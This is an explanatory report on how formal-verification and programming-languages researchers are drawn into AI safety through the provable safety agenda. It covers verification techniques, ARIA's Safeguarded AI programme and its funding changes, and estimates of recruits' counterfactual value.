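# Recruiting formal methods and programming-languages researchers into AI safety

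## What do verification researchers do, and what does provable AI safety ask of them?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a computer system should do and proving that it does. The field goes back to at least the 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra worked out ways to prove programs correct. Programming-languages research is the study of the design of languages, type systems, compilers and program analyses, and of what these can guarantee. The two fields share many people and tools, so this report calls researchers in both "verification researchers".

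Some of these researchers have entered AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from acting in harmful ways. They came through the provable safety agenda, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. The methods they bring are easiest to see on a very small program.

### Sorting a list

Insertion sort puts a list of numbers in ascending order. It sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts that number where it belongs. Below, `[]` is the empty list, and `h :: t` is a list with first element `h` and remainder `t`.

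```
sort([])          = []
sort(h :: t)      = insert(h, sort(t))

insert(i, [])     = [i]
insert(i, h :: t) = i :: (h :: t)       when i ≤ h
                  = h :: insert(i, t)   otherwise
```

A specification is a precise statement, usually a logical formula, of what a system must or must not do. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online verified-programming textbook Software Foundations, specifies that for every list `l`, `sort(l)` must be in order and must be a permutation of `l`, meaning that it has the same elements in some order. Both requirements are necessary, because a function that always returned `[]` would satisfy the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

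Most programmers would test the function on only a few lists. There are infinitely many possible lists, and those of exactly ten 32-bit numbers alone come to 2^320 cases, roughly 10^96. Testing can find a faulty run but can never show that none exists, as ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Methods in Industry*, a survey of the field's practical uses.

Induction avoids this problem. Every list is either empty, written `[]`, or has an element `h` in front of a shorter list `t`, written `h :: t`. So a property holds for all lists if it holds for `[]` and if, whenever it holds for `t`, it also holds for `h :: t`. Suppose we want to prove that sorting always gives an ordered list. For `[]` this is trivial. For `h :: t`, we assume that `sort(t)` is in order. The program inserts `h` into `sort(t)`, so we only need to prove the lemma that inserting a number into an ordered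 list leaves the list in order.

The lemma is proved by a separate induction. If `i ≤ h`, then `i` goes in front and the list is sorted. Otherwise `h` stays in front and `i` goes somewhere into `t`. The element after `h` is then either `i`, which is larger than `h`, or the old first element of `t`, which was already at least `h`. The permutation half follows from a second lemma, that `insert(i, l)` contains exactly `i` and the elements of `l`. This completes the proof, which holds for lists of any length.

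Real sorting code is messier, and programmers do get it wrong. TimSort, the main sorting routine in Java's standard library, finds stretches of the input that are already in order, keeps their lengths on a stack and merges them step by step. According to the comments in the code, every length on the stack exceeds the one that follows it, and also exceeds the following two added together. Java's developers relied on this when they decided how much memory to reserve for the stack. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues set out to prove TimSort correct and found that the claim is false (*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, 2017). Given the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, the code merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. It then checks only the last three and stops, although 120 is now smaller than 80 + 45. The researchers used this flaw to construct an array of 67,108,864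 elements that needs 41 places on the stack. The code reserves only 40, so the program crashed. According to CWI, the Dutch institute where de Gouw worked, the bug had been known since 2013, but an earlier fix had not worked.

### The main tools

Type systems are the one verification tool that nearly every programmer uses. The compiler assigns each expression a type, such as "list of numbers", and before the program runs, it rejects errors such as adding a list to a number. Ordinary types capture very little of a specification. For example, `sort` takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers, but so does a function that always returns `[]`. Richer types can capture the whole specification. Frade's *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* gives the sorting function a type that requires it to return a list together with a proof that the list is in order and is a permutation of the input,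 so nobody can complete the definition without supplying the proof. Designing type systems and proving what they rule out is core work in programming-languages research.

Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs and the machine checks them. The user states the lemmas, picks the induction and fills in any steps the software cannot find. Mathematicians use proof assistants for theorems, and verification researchers use them for the most demanding software, including an operating system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic protocols. These software proofs have taken a lot of work. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proving the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about half a person-day per line of C. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world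 know how to write such proofs.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers need less human help. A solver takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects and searches for values that make it true. To check a claim about a program, a tool uses the solver to search for a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the claim holds. In languages such as Dafny, programmers write the specification beside the code and the tool produces the formulas. Programmers often have to help with a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Finding one can be awkward even for insertion sort. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)* verifies a version that shifts elements within an array. Midway through a shift, the array is not a permutation of the original, so the invariant has to describe the array as it would be with the missing element put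 back. Solver users are mostly software verification groups in universities and some companies. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes how Amazon's cloud division used Dafny to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for access permissions.

A model checker explores every state that a model of a system can reach. The user supplies the model and a property, often written in temporal logic, which adds notions such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The checker either confirms that the property holds or returns a step-by-step trace to a violation. This suits systems in which many parts act at once and bugs come from the order of events, so its users are typically hardware designers and distributed-systems engineers. ASML, which makes lithography machines for chip production, checks specified machine behaviour this way and generates code from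 the models. Amazon engineers used a modelling language called P when they redesigned the S3 storage service so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early. Brooker and Desai recall that many engineers had struggled with TLA+, the company's earlier choice, because it looks more like mathematics than programming.

Abstract interpretation gives up exactness to make program analysis fully automatic. Mathematicians showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will fail when it runs. An analyser can still compute an over-approximation, a set of behaviours that includes all the real ones and perhaps some impossible ones. For example, it might record only that a variable lies between 1 and 100. If no value in that range leads to a division by zero, no real run does either. If the range were 0 to 100, the analyser would raise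 an alarm, possibly a false one. Patrick and Radhia Cousot presented the theory at a programming-languages conference in 1977, and it remains a specialism of that community, whose tools aircraft makers use. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* records the best-known success. In November 2003 the Astrée analyser proved, in an hour and twenty minutes and with no false alarms, that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight control software contain no run-time errors. Airbus was still using Astrée in 2024, according to the speaker notes of ETAPS (2024), a European software conference. Researchers have also applied abstract interpretation to neural networks.

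### Two gaps

All these tools compare a program with a specification. The difference between what the specification requires and what the program does is called the specification-implementation gap, and such a gap made TimSort crash. A proof can close the gap, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. De Gouw and colleagues proved that their repaired TimSort always finishes without throwing an exception, but they did not prove that it sorts.

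Suppose a hospital uses the verified insertion sort to decide which patient a doctor sees next, and a higher score means a more urgent case. The function puts the lowest score first, so the sickest patient waits longest even though the program has no bug and the proof is valid. Even if the scores ran the right way, patients with equal scores should be seen in order of arrival. The specification doesn't set the order of ties, so a program that meets it could put the later arrival first. The specification also doesn't cover speed, and insertion sort becomes very slow on long lists.

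These are cases of the world-specification gap, the difference between what a specification requires and what people need. No proof about the program can close it, because what the hospital needs is not a formula. The 2020 version of the textbook chapter, *Insertion Sort*, warns that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". Its partial remedy is to write two definitions of "in order", one that compares neighbouring elements and one that compares any two positions, and to prove them equivalent. This catches mistakes in the wording of a definition, but it would not have helped the hospital, since both definitions put the lowest score first.

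### What guaranteed safe AI asks for

The best-known version of the provable safety agenda is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for it on the same grounds that favour proving a sorting function correct over testing it. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its failures, can miss some of them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

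The proposal has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a complete proof or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

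A sorting function doesn't need a world model, because its specification concerns only inputs and outputs. Harm from an AI system usually happens later, after somebody has acted on the output. A world model is an attempt to describe those later effects mathematically, and building one takes skill in modelling and abstraction. Some of the work is language design. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing world models as probabilistic programs, and cite Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios. Some of it resembles abstract interpretation, since a simplified model must include everything dangerous that the real system could do. People are too complicated to model exactly, so the proposal is to describe a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check every one, which is an old technique in model checking.

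The model can still be wrong, and the chance of error grows with each step. If it fails with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per step, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a thesis that applies formal methods to autonomous systems, makes the general point that guarantees are only as good as the model.

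Writing the safety specification requires skill at turning a vague wish into a formula and then looking for unwanted behavior that the formula allows. Verification researchers have logics for this, including probabilistic temporal logics, which can express requirements such as "the chance of ever entering this state stays below one in a million". Engineers already write such specifications for robots and flight controllers. The extent to which this can be done for "never give harmful advice" is much disputed.

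The verifier comes closest to the researchers' usual work. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from ad hoc testing, through automatically generated test inputs, up to proofs short enough for a person to read. For strong guarantees, they want at least a calculated limit on how much remains unchecked. The relevant skills are theorem proving, solver-based checking and compositional verification, which means proving something about each part of a system and using those results to derive the claim about the whole. The sorting proof did this on a small scale by using a lemma about `insert`.

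One of the paper's examples, using a language model to translate a program from C into Rust, requires hardly anything new. The specification is that the two programs behave alike and that the new one lacks certain classes of security flaw. The world model is just a set of assumptions about the inputs and what an attacker can do. Other examples, including medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, need world models that nobody has.

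Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable general AI. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The scheme relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but quick to check. A checker of about 300 lines of Python can do it, even if the proof comes from an untrustworthy source. AI systems would write the code and the proofs, while people, with AI assistance, would stay in charge of the specification.

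### The argument from recruitment

Researchers disagree about whether the provable AI safety agenda can ever deliver guarantees for general AI. One argument in its favour is that it will have brought useful experts into AI safety even if the guarantees never come. This argument rests on four premises.

1. The provable safety agenda attracts verification researchers to AI safety.
2. They would not have come otherwise. This premise concerns counterfactual value, the difference a recruit makes compared with what would have happened without the recruitment. It excludes people who were on their way already, and it excludes relabelling, where researchers continue their earlier work under a new heading because the heading attracts money.
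3. Their skills are useful beyond the agenda. Skill transfer, the use of verification expertise on other safety problems, has to be possible in practice.
4. They move to that other work when it matters, for instance if the search for guarantees stalls or if a different problem becomes more urgent.

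## How are these researchers brought into AI safety?

Much technical AI safety research consists of experiments on language models. People who join usually have to know how to train a model, record what happens inside it or build tests that provoke bad behaviour, and employers often want people who already worry about advanced AI. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on type systems may lack those skills and not share that worry. They would have to start as a beginner in a field whose papers their colleagues don't read.

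Verification researchers have to change much less to work on the provable safety agenda. Its open problems have the form they are used to, with a model of a system, a specification, and a way to check the model against the specification. Funders pay for methods these researchers already have, and the results can be theorems for the conferences they already attend. They also don't need a view on whether AI threatens humanity, since someone can spend years on how to prove properties of systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic behavior simply because the question is interesting.

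The largest attempt to recruit people on these terms is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-sponsored research funder. David Dalrymple, who was lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and was its first director.

### The call for theorists

ARIA started with theory because most of the programme depended on it. The goal of its April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was a set of languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, safety specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates that a computer can check quickly. A lead author would eventually combine everyone's work into a dissertation-length reference document. ARIA hoped that in the best case this would matter as much as Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most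 modern databases.

A verification researcher would recognize much of the wish list. ARIA wanted the languages to cover Markov decision processes, which model systems that combine choices with chance, and programs in probabilistic programming languages. It also wanted them to express when one model is a safe simplification of another, the central question of abstract interpretation. The certificates it had in mind included the output of SMT solvers.

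Applicants to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had to define their problem by criteria that could in principle be written in a proof assistant such as Lean. ARIA explained in its *Safeguarded AI Clarification questions* that this meant stating the theorems that would be the main result of a paper if the project succeeded. It gave two existing papers as examples, one on proving that probabilistic programs terminate and one on a verified compiler for a probabilistic language. ARIA also told applicants that the theory projects didn't need new machine learning work, since a later part of the programme would supply it.

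Applicants didn't have to understand everything on the list either. Researchers who model systems mathematically belong to separate groups that don't know each other's abstractions, and ARIA considered this part of the problem. It planned to bring them together at quarterly meetings and survey them confidentially twice a year about how well they worked together. It also wanted to know whether they were using each other's results. One of its stated objectives was a research community that would reach beyond the programme. ARIA also invited people who make mathematics videos and tutorials to apply, so that more engineers could learn the theory.

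ARIA's selection criteria did not include applicants' opinions about AI risk. Reviewers considered whether the project mattered to the programme, whether it was new, well defined and responsible, and whether the team had "intrinsic motivation" to work on it. ARIA explained its concern about catastrophic risks in the call, so applicants knew what the programme was for. They also had to say how their problem differed from what they would have worked on without ARIA, which guards against relabelling work they had already planned.

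The terms were unusual for academic research. ARIA was willing to pay for more than 80 percent of a senior academic's time, to let early-career researchers lead projects, and to fund individuals without a university post. It preferred people who would spend most of their time on the project, and it required open licences for all results. Applicants had under seven weeks to write a proposal, and ARIA planned to reply six weeks after the deadline. It set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year, with an estimated £1.9 million for a second phase, and expected to make 10 to 16 awards.

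### What ARIA paid for

ARIA ended up with more projects than it had expected. Its *Safeguarded AI* web page lists 22 theory projects with 25 named leaders. Thirteen are at British universities. The others are at universities in Tallinn and Pisa, at small companies and research organisations, or led by independent researchers.

ARIA describes their expertise as ranging over dynamical systems, imprecise probability, category theory, type theory and proof theory. Category theory appears to be the most common, since nine of the 22 titles use its vocabulary. It is a very abstract branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, and programming-languages researchers use it to define what programs mean. Some of the people ARIA chose are therefore closer to pure mathematics than to software verification. Others have projects on model checking, types and probabilistic programs, which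 are central topics in formal methods and programming-languages research. At least one leader, Vanessa Kosoy, was already an AI safety researcher.

The list doesn't include grant sizes, but the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* gives them for three of the grants. Alessandro Abate received £234,000 for SAINT, a project on certifying the behaviour of AI agents. It builds on a technique called certificate synthesis.

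Suppose an AI system controls a power grid that is subject to random disturbances. We give every state of the grid a score, which is never negative. The score is 1 in the starting state and at least 1,000 in every state that counts as a blackout. Suppose we can also prove that, from any state, the score does not rise on average in the next step. Then the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the system runs. In general, if *V* is the score, the bound is

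P(ever reaching danger) ≤ *V*(start) / (lowest *V* of any dangerous state).

The scoring rule is the certificate, and mathematicians call the sequence of scores a supermartingale. Another ARIA project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, applies such certificates to requirements written in temporal logic. A good scoring rule can be very hard to find by hand, so researchers train a neural network to propose one and then check it by other means. The bound's reliability still depends on how accurately the model represents the grid.

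Nobuko Yoshida received £85,000 for work on probabilistic session types. An ordinary session type specifies which program sends which message, and in what order. If a shop's program must receive an order before it sends a bill, the type checker rejects code that sends the bill first. Yoshida's project adds probabilities because the behaviour of autonomous components is uncertain.

The largest of the three grants, £682,000, went to Sam Staton for research on categorical probability, which studies how statistical models relate to one another and combine. For example, if one group models the weather and another models demand for electricity, the theory should make clear what the combined model means and which facts about the separate models remain true of it.

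Other work in the programme is more concrete. Ink & Switch, a research lab, publishes a notebook that introduces Petri nets, which represent a system as tokens that move between places. A truck could be a token that moves from "depot" to "on the road". The notebook adds features to these nets one at a time, then uses the extended nets to model an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory.

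Very little of this resembles other AI safety research. The theorists mostly worked on ways to describe and reason about systems, and whether that makes any AI system safer depends on other people using their languages.

### How the programme changed

Those other people were supposed to come from later parts of the programme, but ARIA has since replaced several of those parts. The table gives the sums ARIA announced in its calls, including the call for applications (ARIA, 2024) and a single £18 million grant for machine learning. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised the call for software developers (*ARIA*).

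| Part of the programme | Planned funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m for the first year, £1.9m for a second phase | ARIA funded 22 projects |
| Software platform and user interfaces | £14.2m for 3 to 6 teams | ARIA widened its purpose |
| Machine learning | £18m for one organisation | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 and moved the money to tooling |
| Applications in industry | £5.4m for 10 teams, then £8.4m | ARIA kept the first phase and dropped the second |
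| Cybersecurity | £20m, added in 2026 | ARIA had funded eight projects by October 2026 |

The machine-learning organisation was going to develop AI systems that could write world models and search for proofs. Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and close to that date ARIA stopped the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he wanted would soon arrive without ARIA's help. He already thought he would probably choose none of the applicants, and when a colleague suggested stopping at once, he agreed.

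ARIA moved the £18 million to what it now calls tooling, which covers the theorists' work as well as the software platform. The original aim was to give guarantees for AI that controls physical systems such as power grids. Dalrymple now wanted a toolkit that could also verify ordinary software and hardware and make the work of groups of AI agents easier to audit. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect critical infrastructure.

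ARIA then changed its plans for industrial applications. The first teams had explored uses of guaranteed AI in areas such as pharmaceutical supply chains, and one team interviewed more than 80 people in that industry. ARIA let these projects finish, with possible extensions for a few, but cancelled the larger second phase. The original plan had been to show that a restricted and checked channel, a "gatekeeper", could give people the benefits of powerful AI at much less risk than a general chat interface. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Around this time Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. The theorists kept their contracts and objectives.

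Ammann published a second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. In practice this mostly means cybersecurity. AI makes software flaws easier to find and exploit, but it also makes proofs easier to produce, and a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws.

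The new call suits a different kind of recruit, such as an engineer who has verified an operating system rather than a mathematician with a new semantics for probabilistic programs. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), each building team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, so one team can cost as much as the whole first year of the theory area. ARIA expects teams of two to four people, with up to £200,000 of computing for every eight-week cycle. In each cycle, the team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, a separate team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a new target.

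By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight such projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still takes applications, which it reviews every quarter, and runs a platform where security engineers, verification researchers and AI specialists can look for team-mates. In the theory area, ARIA marked 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed in August 2026, including Yoshida's, though a closed project may simply have reached the end of its contract.

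### What is left after 2027

The programme ends in late 2027, so its value as a recruitment effort depends heavily on what the researchers do afterwards. Ammann expects the most important applications to come later, from "a growing ecosystem of researchers, developers, and adopters". The toolkit, which will be open source, is supposed to keep this ecosystem together. If it makes verification much less work, university groups, start-ups and AI companies will have a reason to keep using and improving it. Ammann also hopes that a few convincing demonstrations will change what other people believe is possible, and so what they attempt.

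The toolkit needs people to maintain it, write its documentation, agree on standards and keep contributors involved, but Ammann's thesis doesn't yet identify them. The cybersecurity projects have a clearer path, because a team can start a company or hand its code to an organisation that will use it. The thesis has no plan for jobs or grants for the theorists once the funding ends.

A community around a toolkit could also survive without doing much for AI safety. Its members might spend the 2030s verifying payment systems. That work would be useful, but it would not support the fourth premise of the recruitment argument, that recruits move to other safety problems when it matters.

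### Other ways in

The other routes are smaller, and several of them require more commitment to AI safety at the start. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit, advertised for a research scientist to work with Max Tegmark on using AI to speed up formal verification. The advertisement, which Helia posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered $70,000 to $180,000 a year for work done remotely or near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its ideal candidate has a doctorate or extensive experience in formal verification, likes machine learning, wants powerful AI to stay under human control, and is concerned that AI with general human-level abilities is "not many decades away". Someone who had never thought about AI risk would be a poor match for this job, though they could have won one of ARIA's theory grants.

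The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, has offered fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and runs a community for academics interested in AI existential safety, the prevention of AI catastrophes that could end or permanently damage humanity. Unlike a one-off grant to a professor, the fellowships can support a young researcher for years. However, applicants must intend to work on existential safety, so the fellowships suit verification students who are already persuaded it matters.

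The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reaches established academics through its ordinary grants. Its workshop on the science of safe AI brought researchers with NSF funding for safe learning-enabled systems, such as robots that use neural networks, together with other AI safety researchers. Rajeev Alur and Corina Păsăreanu, who are well known for their work in verification, were two of the five people who wrote the workshop report. Academics who enter the field this way hardly have to change their professional identity. A professor can attend as an expert on verifying robots, meet people who study chatbots, and leave with ideas for the next grant proposal.

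Seminars and newsletters require even less of researchers. The public Google Groups mailing list *guaranteed-safe-ai* had 219 conversations by September 2025. Orpheus Lummis used it to announce monthly online seminars on topics from probabilistic programming to compact proofs about neural networks. Quinn Dougherty wrote a newsletter and ran a paper club, which once chose a paper on a logic for comparing two probabilistic programs. In November 2024, Dougherty offered spare places at a small Berkeley meeting on AI and formal verification to anyone who sent an email. Researchers can use all this to find collaborators before making any career decision, but none of it pays a salary.

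Agustín Martínez Suñé's path included several of these routes. He earned a doctorate in computer science in Buenos Aires and worked at Oxford on formal verification and machine learning. In January 2025 he gave one of the series' seminars, on using formal planning to keep language-model agents safe, and he asked the mailing list's subscribers to support a benchmark on the same subject. He is now Safeguarded AI's science and technology lead, according to ARIA, and helps run a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers.

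Career advice usually helps people who already care about problems such as AI risk choose a skill to learn. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, mostly reaches such readers. It can therefore help a concerned student become a verification researcher, which takes years, but it's less likely to reach existing verification researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk. 80,000 Hours rates formal verification as only "sometimes recommended", based on a shallow investigation, and links to criticism of the idea. It offers one-to-one advice and help with finding jobs or funding.

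### How many people work on the agenda?

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, gives a very rough estimate of 10 to 100 full-time equivalents working in the area and does not explain how the reviewers arrived at it. The number is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear whom to count. The entry lists whole organisations, such as ARIA and Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, and academics such as Stuart Russell who also work on many other things.

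ARIA's figures allow a partial check of the Shallow Review's range. Assuming a researcher costs £120,000 a year with overheads, the £3.5 million for the first year of theory would pay for about 29 people. The eight cybersecurity projects, at two to four people each, would employ 16 to 32. These figures fit the range but don't narrow it much, because the theory money was for 2024 and 2025, the cybersecurity teams started in 2026, and some people may have worked on both.

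Even a few dozen people could be a lot for this field, given Kleppmann's guess that a few hundred can write the most demanding software proofs. But many people on the agenda are category theorists or machine-learning researchers who have never verified a large program, so the two numbers cover different groups. The full-time equivalents also include people like Kosoy, who worked on AI safety before ARIA funded them, so there must be fewer recruits than people at work.

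## Would they have worked on AI safety anyway?

To estimate counterfactual value, we need to know how likely each recruit was to come anyway, how long they stay, how useful their safety work is, and what they would have done instead. For a single recruit these combine roughly as

added value = (1 − *p*) × *T* × (*u* − *a*)

Here *p* is the chance that the person would have done the same safety work without being recruited, and *T* is the number of years they spend on it. A year of that work helps AI safety by an amount *u*, and a year of whatever they would have done instead helps it by an amount *a*. If we set *u* to 1 for a typical safety researcher, the result is in person-years of typical safety research.

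People easily forget *a*, the value of the work a recruit would otherwise have done. A verification researcher who doesn't work on AI safety might instead prove a cryptographic library correct, which makes computers harder for both AI systems and people to break into. If a year of that work is worth a fifth of a year of safety research, each year the recruit spends on safety adds only the equivalent of 0.8 years of safety research.

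The recruitment programme as a whole also uses money that could have paid for something else, and the work may speed up progress in AI capabilities. For example, a proof checker automatically verifies whether a language model's proof is right, and AI developers can train models on the results.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A funder gives grants to 20 verification researchers. Twelve of them relabel existing work, so their papers gain a paragraph on AI safety in the introduction and are otherwise the papers they would have written. Five really do switch to safety problems, but go back to their old subject when the grant ends after 18 months. Three stay for five years, though one of the three had already decided to work on safety and would have found another funder. With *u* = 1 and *a* = 0, the programme adds

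5 × 1.5 + 2 × 5 = 17.5 person-years.

The funder could truthfully report that it supported 20 researchers, but two people account for 10 of the 17.5 person-years, and the funder may not have known at the start which two they would be. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Added person-years |
|---|---|
| No change | 17.5 |
| One of the two would also have come anyway | 12.5 |
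| Both would have come anyway | 7.5 |
| The person who would have come anyway would have come two years later | 19.5 |
| The two stay for ten years instead of five | 27.5 |
| Three of the twelve relabellers switch for 18 months | 22 |
| The five who switch spend their first nine months learning and produce nothing useful | 13.75 |
| Everyone's safety work is half as useful as a typical researcher's | 8.75 |
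| Everyone's alternative work would have been a fifth as useful for safety | 14 |

Getting a quarter of the relabellers to switch for the length of a grant adds 4.5 person-years, slightly less than the 5 added by keeping one more person for five years. An evaluation that is wrong about whether the two long-term recruits would have come anyway will therefore be wrong about the whole programme, and this is the hardest of the questions to answer.

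If the 20 grants cost £4.2 million, each added person-year costs £240,000, twice the £120,000 assumed earlier for employing a researcher with overheads. Somebody also has to pay the long-term recruits after their grants run out. The same £4.2 million would pay for 35 person-years from people who already want to do safety research. Most of them would know nothing about verification, but the grants are still the better purchase only if the recruits are at least twice as useful per year as these people, or if there aren't enough good applicants to hire.

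Training newcomers can look far cheaper. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research's evaluation of a programme in which newcomers try out safety research, led to an estimate of about $30,000 per new researcher. A commenter on the assessment assumes that each does the equivalent of ten years' work, which comes to $3,000 a year. That is about a hundredth of the cost in the invented example, but it leaves out the salaries that other people will pay for those ten years, whereas a research grant is mostly salary.

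The effect on AI capabilities can't be converted into person-years. If every AI company used one good tool for training, the harm from faster capabilities progress could outweigh the benefit of a small programme. But the harm, like the benefit, has to be compared with what would have happened anyway. If companies are already paying for such tools, a few academics probably don't make much difference to when the tools arrive.

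### What does it cost to redirect a scientist?

The example assumed that 12 of 20 grantees relabel. No one seems to have counted how many verification researchers do this, but there is good evidence from medicine on how reluctant scientists are to change direction.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also publishes requests for applications, which set aside money for topics the agency chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic.

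Myers paired each potential applicant with each request, which gave about 20.2 million pairs. For every pair, an algorithm scored how similar the text of the scientist's earlier publications was to the objectives in the request, with higher scores when both often used the same rare terms. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on this similarity, the money available and the number of competitors the scientist could expect. The model also accounted for scientists who apply for everything.

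On average, a given scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given request. That chance depended much more on similarity than on money. In the models in Myers's appendix that put the two on a common scale, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in funding. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the closest matches. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

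Myers's main result is that it takes a fourfold increase in funding to move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity. An abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change "a qualitatively small difference". Myers's example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys shows how small it is. One standard deviation is about the difference between testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, also on monkeys.

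The changes didn't always last either. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the working paper, reports that many scientists went back to their earlier interests after the award ended. They resemble the five people in the invented example who left after 18 months. But Myers also found that the requests attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted funding.

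It may take less money to get verification researchers to change topics than to get virologists to do so. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a researcher who switches from proving things about compilers to proving things about AI agents can keep the same laptop. NIH staff also told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps in what the agency funds, so the requested topics may be ones that scientists like less than average. ARIA, by contrast, asked for work on semantics and proof certificates, which is close to the ideal job for some theorists.

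Even so, ARIA's grants were far smaller than the NIH's price for getting researchers to change topics. If ARIA spent the £3.5 million it planned for the first year of theory, its 22 projects got about £160,000 each on average. At anything like NIH prices, that would not pay for a researcher to move from dengue to monkey immunodeficiency, let alone from session types to preventing AI catastrophes.

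Myers's findings suggest that most people who answer a funding call are those who would have to change their work least. This is a difficulty for the recruitment argument, because the familiar problems that attract verification researchers to the provable safety agenda also let them take the money and carry on much as before. A funder who wants to avoid this has to require bigger changes, and will then get fewer applicants and have to pay more for each.

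### Careers before and after

We can also compare particular people's work before and after May 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues published the guaranteed safe AI paper. The date is only a rough dividing line, since Tegmark and Omohundro had made a similar proposal in 2023. New vocabulary is weak evidence that someone's research has changed. Asking questions they had no reason to ask before, or continuing to ask them after their funding ends, is stronger evidence.

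Sanjit Seshia and Jeannette Wing are among the most prominent verification researchers connected with guaranteed safe AI, and both were working on the subject before it had that name. Wing wrote *Trustworthy AI* (2021) "to rally the computing community" behind a long-term research programme, and she addressed formal methods researchers in particular. These researchers usually write *M* ⊨ *P* to mean that the system *M* satisfies the property *P*. Wing proposed *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, where *D* describes both the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it will be used on later. For example, a recruiting tool might be fair only to applicants who resemble those in its training data, so a proof of fairness has to state which applicants it covers.

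Wing also cites Seshia and colleagues on how to specify a system that contains a neural network, such as a self-driving car. Several tools for verifying neural networks already existed, including some for aircraft collision avoidance. Verification researchers were therefore moving into AI by 2021, independently of the guaranteed safe AI paper. Seshia and Wing are both co-authors of that paper, so they are better described as founders of the agenda than as recruits to it. The agenda might still have changed what they work on. Wing's examples in 2021 were misread stop signs and biased hiring tools, and Seshia's earlier work was largely about vehicles and robots. A run of later papers by either of them on general-purpose AI and catastrophic harm would be evidence of a shift.

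Some people who look like recruits had been interested in AI safety for years. Vanessa Kosoy published a "learning-theoretic" research agenda for AI alignment in 2018, and ARIA later funded a project called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". In this case, the funding could only have increased the amount of safety work, by paying for hours or assistants that no other funder would have paid for.

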